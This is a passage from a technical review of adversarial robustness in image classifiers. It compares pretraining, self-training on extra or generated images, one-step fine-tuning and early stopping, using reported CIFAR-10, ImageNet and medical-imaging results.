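This argument is incomplete, because a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also learns non-robust features. Inherited features can explain the difference between 57.33% and 1.34% only if they are more fragile than the features the network would have learned from the target images, or if the network relies on them more.

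Zhang, Sang and colleagues used universal perturbations to trace the fine-tuned networks' non-robust features to the pretrained network. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network when added to almost any image. Because it does not depend on a particular image, it shows which patterns the network responds to in general. The result is good evidence that fine-tuned networks inherit non-robust features, though it does not establish that inherited features account for the whole loss of robustness. They also linked robustness after fine-tuning to the distance between the source and target datasets, and examined the effects of network size and the source task.

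### Attacks made on the public network

If fine-tuned networks keep fragile features from a public backbone, an attacker should be able to find those features in the backbone itself, without access to the fine-tuned network. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested this with an attack that uses only the pretrained network. Rezaei and Liu had developed the attack against networks in which only the last layer was retrained. Chin and colleagues tested whether it also works after full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

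Researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained 18-layer ResNet on five datasets of photographs, and trained the same architecture from scratch on each. An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the attacker alters them.

| Target dataset | Fine-tuned, clean accuracy | Fine-tuned, attack success | From scratch, clean accuracy | From scratch, attack success |
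|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 81.8% | 89.4% | 70.8% | 6.0% |
| Birds | 77.7% | 50.3% | 69.8% | 6.1% |
| Human actions | 77.2% | 73.8% | 51.9% | 5.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 75.4% | 54.8% | 59.9% | 6.7% |
| Flowers | 95.7% | 14.1% | 87.4% | 3.0% |

When Chin and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded on 86% to 96% of images. Full fine-tuning therefore removed some of the weakness, and most of it on the flowers dataset. Across training methods and datasets, the attack worked better the closer a network had stayed to the pretrained one, measured by either weights or features.

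The perturbation limit was very large, 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 steps out of 255. Success rates at a limit of 8/255 could be much lower. Damage to the images cannot explain the results, because equally large changes fooled the networks trained from scratch only 3% to 7% of the time. Those low rates do not show that the networks trained from scratch are robust, because the attacker designed the changes for an unrelated network. An attack aimed directly at them might have succeeded easily.

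In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues studied the same risk on a larger scale. They fine-tuned 352 networks from 21 families of public backbones, using four datasets and four fine-tuning techniques. The backbones had learned by self-supervision, which replaces human labels with tasks such as solving a jigsaw made from the image. Most were convolutional, and a few were vision transformers.

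Arakelyan and colleagues attacked each network with adversarial examples made on other networks built from the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings. These attackers knew the backbone and varying amounts about how the target was built, such as its dataset or fine-tuning technique. Another attack, which used only the backbone, did better than a strong method that sends the target many queries, and it often came close to an attack with full access. The researchers concluded that knowing the backbone's weights is about as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the target network was built.

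All 352 networks had pretrained backbones, so these results measure the danger of sharing a backbone, not the effect of pretraining on robustness in general. Studies that test only fine-tuned models, such as *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026), cannot show whether pretraining makes a network more or less robust than training from scratch.

### Medical images

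Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, included networks trained from scratch. They also varied the pretraining of the surrogate, the attacker's own network, which is used to make the adversarial examples. The tasks were detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in images of lymph nodes.

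The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which for a single disease is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the network ranks every pair in the wrong order. The perturbation limit was about 2.5 steps out of 255, which they judged visually subtle for all three kinds of image. The results below are for surrogates with the same architecture and training data as the target network.

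| Target network | Surrogate | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| From scratch | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| From scratch | From scratch | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Pretrained | From scratch | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

For retina and chest images, adversarial examples transferred much better between two pretrained networks than between two networks trained from scratch. The pretrained retina network's AUC fell from the highest in the table to the lowest possible value.

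In the last row, however, where the surrogate had no pretraining, the pretrained target kept a higher AUC on all three kinds of image than the target trained from scratch did. The pretrained networks' weakness therefore lay in what they had in common with the attacker's network, since if ImageNet pretraining had made them more fragile in every respect, they should have done worse against this surrogate too. The pattern is less consistent when the two networks have different architectures. The pretrained target still did better on retina and lymph node images, but it did worse on chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.59 against 0.64.

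Bortsova and colleagues suggested two reasons why pretrained networks are similar. Two copies of the same architecture start fine-tuning from identical weights, and both may keep features learned on ImageNet. Identical weights cannot fully explain the similarity, because pretraining also made attacks transfer better between different architectures, which share no weights. On the retina images, attacks made on one pretrained network lowered the AUC of another with a different architecture to 0.24, compared with 0.55 when both had trained from scratch.

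On the lymph node images, by contrast, attacks transferred less well between pretrained networks. Pretraining did not improve the clean AUC on these images, but it added 0.08 on the retina images and 0.03 on the chest X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues proposed that the more ImageNet features help with a new task, the more of them a network keeps and the more it has in common with other pretrained networks. Three datasets are too few to establish such a relationship. The lymph node exception disappeared when the researchers trained the target networks on a tenth of the data. Attacks then lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.73 with pretraining and from 0.81 to 0.78 without it.

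The smaller datasets also show that pretraining can improve a network's performance while making it more vulnerable to attack. With about 3,900 retina images, the network trained from scratch reached an AUC of only 0.61, too low to be of much use, and the attack lowered it to 0.60. The pretrained network reached 0.88, but the attack lowered it to 0.13 when the surrogate was also pretrained and had the same architecture.

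### Clean accuracy and image size

Higher clean accuracy could distort these comparisons, because a network that classifies more images correctly has more correct classifications that an attack can change. It cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, since it would have given the pretrained network an advantage, and that network was still 56 points behind. On the flower photographs, the same advantage might explain part of the pretrained network's lead under AutoAttack.

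A subtler possibility is that the features that make pretrained networks accurate also make them fragile. If so, any network that became equally accurate by another route would be equally vulnerable. Chin and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with DELTA, a fine-tuning method that penalizes a network when its features drift from those of the pretrained network. They replaced the pretrained starting weights with random ones but kept the penalty, so the new network still learned to imitate the pretrained features on the target images.

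Clean accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points across the five datasets. The success rate of the attack made on the pretrained network fell by 29 to 58 points, including from 95.7% to 37.9% on dogs and from 58.8% to 7.3% on birds. Two further changes that made the imitation less exact lowered the success rate to between 3% and 11%. They reduced clean accuracy only slightly, except on dogs, where it was 6.3 points below DELTA's. A network can therefore get most of the accuracy benefit of pretraining without most of the vulnerability to this attack. The experiment doesn't show how the new networks would fare against an attack aimed directly at them.

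Image size could matter more than clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Enlarging a CIFAR image to the usual ImageNet size turns its 3,072 colour values into 150,528. An attacker who works on the enlarged image can change each value separately. Goodfellow and colleagues' account implies that many small changes add up, so a control that received the original small images would have an unfair advantage.

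Using enlarged images for both networks removes that advantage but may not remove the effect of size. An enlarged CIFAR image is blurred and contains almost no fine detail. Training from scratch on such images does little to make a network respond to fine detail, whereas an ImageNet backbone has learned to respond to it from sharp photographs. An attacker can add fine detail to the blurred image and trigger responses in the backbone that the target images rarely produce. The vulnerability would still come from pretraining, but the gap on CIFAR-10 would be larger than the gap with sharp target photographs. Standard pretraining on the 32×32 version of ImageNet, followed by standard fine-tuning, would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of image size.

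### An experiment with the opposite result

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that ordinary pretraining makes networks more robust to direct attacks. They compared standard fine-tuning with standard training from scratch on five pairs of source and target datasets, four of digit images and one of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy on all five. In one pair, the source was about 604,000 images of house numbers and the target was 600 handwritten digits. With pixel changes limited to about 16 steps out of 255, robust accuracy was 50.86% for the network trained from scratch and 84.96% for the fine-tuned one.

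The team attacked the fine-tuned networks directly with the single-step fast gradient sign method, which is weak. They also attacked each network with adversarial examples made on its source network, much as Chin and colleagues did with public backbones. For one pair of handwritten digit datasets, these examples reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 17.53%, lower than the direct attack did, which shows how much the direct attack could miss.

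A direct attacker with full access to the target network could also use the borrowed examples, so that network's true robust accuracy was at most 17.53%, and the single-step attack had overstated it. The network trained from scratch kept more than 80% of its accuracy on examples from the same source, but it had been trained independently of the source network, so this is only weak evidence of how it would fare under a stronger direct attack.

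*Two Sides of the Same Coin* offers two explanations for the apparent gain. The first is that pretraining adds data, and Schmidt and colleagues had argued that robustness requires more data. The second is that fine-tuned networks had smaller gradients, so their loss changed more slowly as the image changed. Small gradients are ambiguous evidence, because overconfidence can also produce them, and Croce and Hein found that this overconfidence makes attacks fail on networks that are not robust.

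The explanation based on data has more support. As the team reduced the number of labelled target images, the network trained from scratch lost much of its robustness, while the fine-tuned one hardly changed. With 50 target images and a limit of about 8 steps, robust accuracy was 71.45% from scratch and 85.49% after fine-tuning. Increasing the number of source images from 1,000 to 500,000 also raised robust accuracy. These results come from the same single-step attack, but changing the amount of data seems less likely to distort its results than changing the kind of training.

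The team also tested how similarity between the source and target datasets affects robustness. They pretrained networks on 5,000 images of either house numbers or handwritten digits, then fine-tuned them on the same 600 other handwritten digits. Pretraining on handwritten digits gave higher clean accuracy and robust accuracy under the direct attack, but it also made the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples made on the source network. The more similar source thus helped more with the target task, but left the fine-tuned network with more in common with the source network, which an attacker might use.

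Differences in the data may explain part of the conflict with the result on CIFAR-10. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the source and target shared classes and the target datasets were small, so pretraining could make up for a shortage of relevant images. CIFAR-10 is much larger and has far less in common with its source, so a network had less to gain from pretraining and could still inherit fragile features. The results on flower photographs fit this pattern if the shortage of target images matters most. The flower dataset that Chin and colleagues used has only 20 training images per class, and Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that the pretrained network did better under AutoAttack on flowers.

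## The case that more data and better use of it do as much

The pretrained network of Hendrycks and colleagues was trained on more than a million images that were not used to train its control, so a sceptic can accept the gain they measured but doubt that it required pretraining. On this view, pretraining is one way to use extra images and computation, and often a poor one, because most of the training is on a task the network will never be used for. Adversarial training on the target task, with more images and more computation, should do at least as well. Results on CIFAR-10 now favour this view. Networks that use generated images instead of pretraining reach about 70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.92% for the 2019 pretrained network.

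### Longer training in place of pretraining

The first doubts about pretraining concerned ordinary accuracy. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random weights. Both were trained to find objects in COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training photographs. They were scored by average precision, which measures how well a network finds objects and draws boxes around them, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a 50-layer ResNet as the backbone, the pretrained network led by 40.3 to 36.8 after 180,000 training steps. Its lead was 0.3 points after 360,000 steps, and after 540,000 steps the network trained from scratch was ahead by 41.3 to 41.1.

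The network trained from scratch took three times as many steps on COCO as the pretrained one, but the pretrained one had also taken steps on ImageNet. He and colleagues assumed 100 passes through ImageNet, or 128 million images, followed by 24 passes through COCO, which add about 3 million. The network trained from scratch made 72 passes through COCO and saw about 8.5 million images. COCO photographs are much larger than ImageNet ones, so it is fairer to count pixels. By that count the two routes are nearly equal, at about 9.5 trillion pixels with pretraining and 9.1 trillion without. He and colleagues concluded that ImageNet pretraining speeds up learning but does not necessarily improve the final result.

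They also found cases where this conclusion doesn't hold. With 10,000 COCO images, networks with and without pretraining still scored about the same, at 26.0 and 25.9. With 1,000 images, the pretrained network scored 9.9 and the other 3.5, or 5.4 after a search for better training settings. The pretrained network also scored higher, 82.7 to 77.6, on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset with about 15,000 training images and fewer objects in each.

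None of these experiments involved an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted the finding for ordinary accuracy but argued that robustness behaves differently. Consistent with the finding, pretraining hardly changed their own models' clean accuracy. The exceptions in the COCO experiments, where pretraining helped when target images were scarce, suggest a possible reason for the difference. If robustness takes more images than ordinary accuracy, as Schmidt and colleagues argued, CIFAR-10 may be large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness.

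Longer training does not carry over as a remedy either. When Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 alone in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, robust accuracy fell towards the end of training while clean accuracy was still rising. The decline disappeared when they added 500,000 images.

Two parts of the argument do apply to robustness. First, a comparison that ignores the resources used for pretraining favours the pretrained network. Second, He and colleagues suggested that people with a particular task in mind may do better to collect data for that task than for pretraining.

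### Robust self-training

In 2019 two teams independently followed much the same advice without paying anyone to label the new images. Carmon and colleagues called their method robust self-training, and it needs unlabelled images that resemble the target dataset. For CIFAR-10, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32 pictures gathered by typing words into search engines, from which CIFAR-10's creators had picked their images by hand. Most of the collection shows none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They removed near-copies of CIFAR-10's test images and, for each of the ten classes, kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it most confidently.

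The method then has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images, with no attacks. This network classified 96.0% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Use it to give each of the 500,000 extra images a pseudo-label, which is simply its best guess.
2. Mix the two sets. Each batch of 256 images contained 128 from CIFAR-10 and 128 from the extra set.
3. Train a new network from random weights, with an adversarial loss, on the mixture.

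Step 3 minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j),$$

where the first sum covers the $n$ = 50,000 labelled images and the second covers the $m$ = 500,000 extra images $\tilde{x}_j$ with their pseudo-labels $\tilde{y}_j$. The weight $w$ is 0.1, so the two sets count equally. $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the TRADES loss with $\beta$ = 6.

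A wrong pseudo-label does less harm here than one might expect, because only the first term of the TRADES loss uses it. If the first network labels a picture of a truck as a car, the first term trains the new network to make the same mistake. The second term still trains it to give the same answer before and after an attack, which is useful whatever the picture shows. Adversarially trained networks need this second kind of training more, since they get far more test images wrong because of attacks than because of ordinary mistakes.

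An experiment on photographs of house numbers supports this. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels of the same images raised it only to 86.4%. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the pseudo-labels less accurate. Even when 48% of them were wrong, the network was 6.3 points more robust than the best one trained without the unlabelled images.

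New images seem necessary, because altered copies of the old ones did not work as well. Carmon and colleagues tried two strong forms of data augmentation, which enlarges a dataset by transforming its images. One, which blanks out a random square in each image, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.5% to 51.2%, still below what a well-tuned network reached without it. The other, a learned set of transformations, had no effect.

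### Against the 2019 pretraining result

Carmon and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 28-10, the same architecture as Hendrycks and colleagues, so the two networks can be compared. The perturbation limit is 8/255 throughout.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial pretraining | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1% | 89.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 5 restarts | 57.7% | 62.5% |
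| AutoAttack | 54.92% | 59.53% |

The 59.53% comes from RobustBench and the 54.92% from Croce and Hein. Self-training scores 4.6 to 5.7 points higher under every attack, and its clean accuracy is also higher. Its control was a network of the same architecture, trained with the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 alone and stopped at its best point. The control scored 54.1% under the 40-step attack, so the extra images and the longer training they made possible added about 8.4 points.

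Carmon and colleagues cautioned that their network and the pretrained one are "less directly comparable", because the extra data and the training method both differ. The difference in data matters most. ImageNet supplied 1.28 million images, all with labels that people had checked. But the 500,000 tiny images came from the same collection as CIFAR-10, and a classifier had picked them for their resemblance to CIFAR-10, so they are closer to a larger CIFAR-10 than to a different dataset. The comparison shows that half a million images similar to the target data helped more than 1.28 million general ones. It does not show whether mixing images into the training is better than pretraining on those same images. Testing that would require a network adversarially pretrained on the 500,000 tiny images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

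The results of Uesato and colleagues are less favourable to extra data. Their method also trains on pseudo-labels, with an added term that rewards stable predictions, and they used a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and slightly fewer filters. With 200,000 extra images, its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 62.18%, about five points above that of a published TRADES network trained without extra images. Under MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack, the advantage was only 0.77 points (53.35% against 52.58%), or about one standard error. The pretrained network had scored 52.9% under a different strong attack on a tenth of the test images, so these results show no clear difference between it and the network trained with extra images. Uesato and colleagues got better results from deeper networks, including 56.30% under MultiTargeted with 106 layers, but they did not train a network that deep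 without the extra images.

### When the extra images are less relevant

Extra images help only if they are relevant, and both teams measured how much relevance matters. Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from the same collection and trained a smaller network on each mixture. With 80% selected images, robust accuracy was close to its level with the full selection. With half, it was still noticeably higher than with CIFAR-10 alone. With only random images, the gain was negligible, though the extra images did no harm.

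Their theory predicts a larger penalty for irrelevant data. In the simple model of Schmidt and colleagues, if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples belongs to the two classes and the rest is noise, self-training needs a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. When half the examples are relevant, it needs four times as many in total as when all are, and therefore twice as many relevant ones.

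Uesato and colleagues did see harm. They selected images by search word and then by a classifier's confidence, and tried three cut-offs.

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step attack | Robust, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

The largest set produced the worst network, which was less robust under the MultiTargeted attack than the TRADES network trained without extra images. Uesato and colleagues blamed this on the many unsuitable images that a looser cut-off lets in. Carmon and colleagues did not have this problem with a set of the same size, probably because they searched the whole collection and had trained their classifier to reject images from outside the ten classes.

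In a smaller experiment, Uesato and colleagues changed the source of the extra images but kept their number fixed. Training on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images alone gave a robust accuracy of about 32%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images raised it to 54.1%, while adding the same number from the Tiny Images dataset raised it to 48.6%. The gain from this somewhat different source was about three quarters as large.

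Pretraining has an advantage over self-training when the extra images are unlike the target's. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy dropped by only about one point. Self-training has to assign every extra image to one of the target's classes, so a teapot might be labeled a frog. In pretraining the teapot keeps its own label, and the network can learn from it how to recognize edges and shapes that survive an attack. For a task with no large pool of similar images, a different dataset may be the only extra data available.

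### Generated images

More recent work generates relevant images instead of searching for them. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. In the method that now dominates CIFAR-10, researchers train a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's own training images, then adversarially train the classifier on a mixture of real and generated images.

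*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares networks trained with different numbers of generated images. Several have the same architecture as the 2019 networks, so they can be compared with those networks under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet | 87.1% | 54.92% |
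| Self-training, 500,000 tiny images | 89.7% | 59.53% |
| 1 million generated images | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million generated images | 92.44% | 67.31% |

With 20 million generated images, the network is 12.4 points more robust than the pretrained one and has higher clean accuracy. Some of that difference reflects several years of progress in training methods. But Huang and colleagues list a slightly deeper network, trained without generated images, that reached 55.27%, so most of the gain seems to come from the images and the longer training that goes with them.

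The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so apart from the assumptions built into its design, the generated images contain no information that the 50,000 originals lacked. The originals must therefore have contained far more information useful for robustness than earlier adversarial training extracted. The data shortage that pretraining seemed to address was partly a failure of earlier methods to use the data they had.

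Larger networks reach higher robust accuracy. The best convolutional network in the comparison, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 71.07%. The best network of any kind, a vision transformer, reached 72.03%, and its clean accuracy was 95.13%. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the transformer's internal features towards those of the diffusion model. They describe no pretraining on another dataset for either network. The 72.03% may not be the record as of 2026, because their comparison leaves out the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, also with generated images.

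More images and larger networks will probably not close the whole gap. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 found that robust accuracy rises with both but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. Poor-quality generated images also limited the benefit of a larger dataset in those experiments.

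Generated images and pretraining can also work together. Huang and colleagues reported some of the best CIFAR-10 results without pretraining, but they used it for their main experiments on ImageNet, a harder dataset. In these experiments, on full-size photographs at a limit of 4/255, they started from publicly available networks pretrained at large scale without labels. One was a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B. Adversarial training on ImageNet gave it a robust accuracy of 49.40%. Using 4 million generated images raised this to 54.34%, and the added loss term raised it to 56.42%.

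### The cost of each new task

The main reply in defense of pretraining is that it saves work, because once a network has been pretrained, anyone can adapt it to many tasks. Kaiming He and colleagues acknowledged this advantage for ordinary accuracy, noting that pretrained networks are free to download and quick to fine-tune.

Pretraining greatly reduces the training needed to make a network robust on each new task. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five passes through CIFAR-10, or 250,000 images. Carmon and colleagues trained for 39,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 10 million images, 40 times as many for one target dataset. Their run took 28 hours on four graphics processors. A new target dataset would need a new pool of extra images and another full run.

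Whether pretraining reduces the total amount of training depends on the number of tasks. If adversarial pretraining takes 100 passes through ImageNet, the length that He and colleagues assumed for ordinary pretraining, it processes 128 million images. Training for each task then processes about 9.7 million fewer images than self-training, so pretraining lowers the total from the fourteenth task on. A team with a single task and no pretrained network to download would do better with self-training, which also gave the more robust network on CIFAR-10.

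The recipe with generated images takes much more compute. The Wide ResNet with 20 million of them trained for 2,400 epochs. Even if an epoch there means only 50,000 images, that comes to 120 million, nearly as many as in the imagined pretraining run, not counting the compute needed to train the diffusion model and generate the images. Training this way therefore takes about as much compute as pretraining, and it has to be repeated for every target dataset.

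### One-step adversarial fine-tuning

Pretraining may also reduce the compute needed for each step of adversarial training. With seven-step PGD, the network makes eight passes over each batch, seven to build the adversarial examples and one to update the weights. The one-step fast gradient sign method needs only two passes, so it should take about a quarter of the time. But one-step training from scratch often leaves the network with no resistance to PGD, as Mądry and colleagues found. The network can lose this resistance abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

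Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that this collapse does not happen during fine-tuning at the usual perturbation limits. They took two transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five datasets with either one-step or seven-step attacks. These are the results for full fine-tuning of one of them, a Swin transformer, at a limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured against ten-step PGD, and times are for a single GPU.

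| Target dataset | Robust, seven-step | Robust, one-step | Minutes, seven-step | Minutes, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.08% | 57.60% | 828 | 235 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.17% | 35.74% | 827 | 236 |
| Caltech256 (everyday objects) | 50.24% | 50.13% | 810 | 231 |
| Dogs | 24.48% | 23.82% | 397 | 113 |
| Flowers | 48.43% | 47.37% | 34 | 10 |

On average across the five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning this transformer, the one-step method took a quarter of the time, with robust accuracy 1.39 points lower at 8/255 and 0.39 points lower at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher at both limits. Under AutoAttack, the gap in robust accuracy averaged half a point or less on the dogs and flowers datasets, so a weak test does not explain why it is small.

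On Caltech256, however, full fine-tuning with one attack step began to overfit at a perturbation size of 12/255. Linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed, stayed stable even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that when fewer weights can change, it is harder for training to reach the degenerate solution that resists only single-step attacks.

The comparison with training from scratch is weaker than the rest of the study. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256 at 8/255, and its robust accuracy against PGD was near zero by the end of one-step training. But the ResNet-50 is convolutional and the fine-tuned networks were transformers, so they differed in both architecture and pretraining. Pretraining is the more likely explanation for the difference, because other studies they cite found the same collapse in transformers trained from scratch, but a proper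 test would be to fine-tune a pretrained convolutional network.

One-step training can also work without pretraining. Starting the step from a random point within the perturbation limit adds almost no time, and in earlier work it raised the robust accuracy of networks trained from scratch by more than seven percentage points. Penalizing the network when its gradients point in different directions at nearby points raised robust accuracy by more than ten. In Zhao and Bagchi's fine-tuning experiments, neither remedy improved average robustness, and the second took 51% more time, so people who use pretraining don't need to look for a remedy.

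## Does the gain survive a better baseline and stronger attacks?

Most of the robustness gain that Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2019 disappears when the pretrained network is compared with a network trained from scratch with early stopping. They found that pretraining made their network 11.6 points more robust than its control on CIFAR-10. Using a stronger attack alone barely changes the gap. Under AutoAttack, the pretrained network leads the original adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues by 10.9 points, but it leads an early-stopped network trained from scratch by only 1.5 points.

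### Overfitting in adversarial training

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones. Overfitting rarely does deep networks much harm in ordinary training, and people commonly train them for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does more harm in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training.

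The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, dropped after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy reached 56.8%. It then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. After the extra training, the network therefore classified 820 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, even though its loss on attacked training images kept falling.

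The same thing happened on the other datasets they tried. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point in training.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

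For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released network. Its results varied by about nine points over the last five epochs, so the final figure is uncertain.

This decline happens over many epochs of training against PGD itself and removes only part of the network's robustness, unlike the catastrophic overfitting that can ruin one-step training. Network size doesn't explain the decline. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of many widths, and all of them ended up much less robust than at their best checkpoint.

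The remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, attacked them at intervals during training and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. With an 18-layer ResNet, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images is improper, but it inflated the result by only 0.2 points, to 53.3%.

Penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images did not clearly improve on early stopping. Adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised the 18-layer network's best robust accuracy to 59.8%, a clear improvement over early stopping alone, so extra data can still help when training is stopped early.

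Other methods lost their apparent advantage over plain adversarial training. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on using an early checkpoint, and that robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they ran TRADES to the end. They also found that plain adversarial training with early stopping did as well as TRADES at its best.

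### An early-stopped control for the 2019 network

The control in the 2019 comparison probably overfitted in the same way, whether it was a new network or the one Mądry and colleagues had already published. The learning rate in the 2019 study declined gradually, but Rice and colleagues found that networks still overfit under gradual schedules, and that the best checkpoints from these schedules are worse than those from a schedule with a sudden drop. The control's perfect accuracy on attacked training images also suggests severe overfitting.

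Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network for five epochs at a low learning rate. The networks of Rice and colleagues were most robust during a similar short period, just after the first drop in the learning rate. Hendrycks and colleagues did not call their short fine-tuning early stopping, but it probably had much the same effect.

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 28-10, the architecture of the 2019 pretrained network, from scratch with plain adversarial training. Its best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 57.7% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 57.4% for the pretrained network under its own team's 20-step attack. The attacks differed in detail, and a slightly stronger implementation lowered the from-scratch figure to 56.8%, so the two networks seem equally robust to PGD.

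Early stopping lets a network become robust before it overfits, which could also be why pretraining is useful. But early stopping needs no source dataset, and it shortens training instead of lengthening it.

### The comparison under AutoAttack

PGD may overestimate the robustness of one of these networks more than the other's, so the comparison needs a stronger attack applied in the same way to both. The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack, which its maintainers run on each network independently of the people who trained it. They exclude networks with features, such as random behaviour, that are known to defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness. They also mark networks that used extra data, because such data give "a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy".

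RobustBench has no Wide ResNet 28-10 trained with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, so the closest controls are deeper or wider networks. The last column gives the pretrained network's lead over each control in percentage points.

| Training | Wide ResNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lead of pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 28-10 | 87.11% | 54.92% | – |
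| From scratch (Mądry and colleagues) | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 10.88 |
| From scratch with TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 1.84 |
| From scratch, early-stopped (Rice and colleagues) | 34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 1.50 |

The better baseline removes 9.4 of the 10.9 points, or 86% of the gap. The remaining 1.5 points are about twice the standard error of 0.7, so the random choice of test images could explain them, though it probably doesn't explain all of them. The TRADES figure slightly favors the control, because its perturbation limit was 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

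The controls are also larger than the pretrained network. A Wide ResNet 34-10 has about a quarter more weights than a 28-10 because each of its three stages has five blocks instead of four. A 34-20 also has twice as many filters, which quadruples the weights in most layers and brings the total to about five times that of a 28-10. Larger networks tend to be more robust, so a control of equal size would probably score somewhat below 53.42%. The difference may be small, since the reported robust accuracy under PGD was 58% for the 34-20 and 57.7% for the 28-10.

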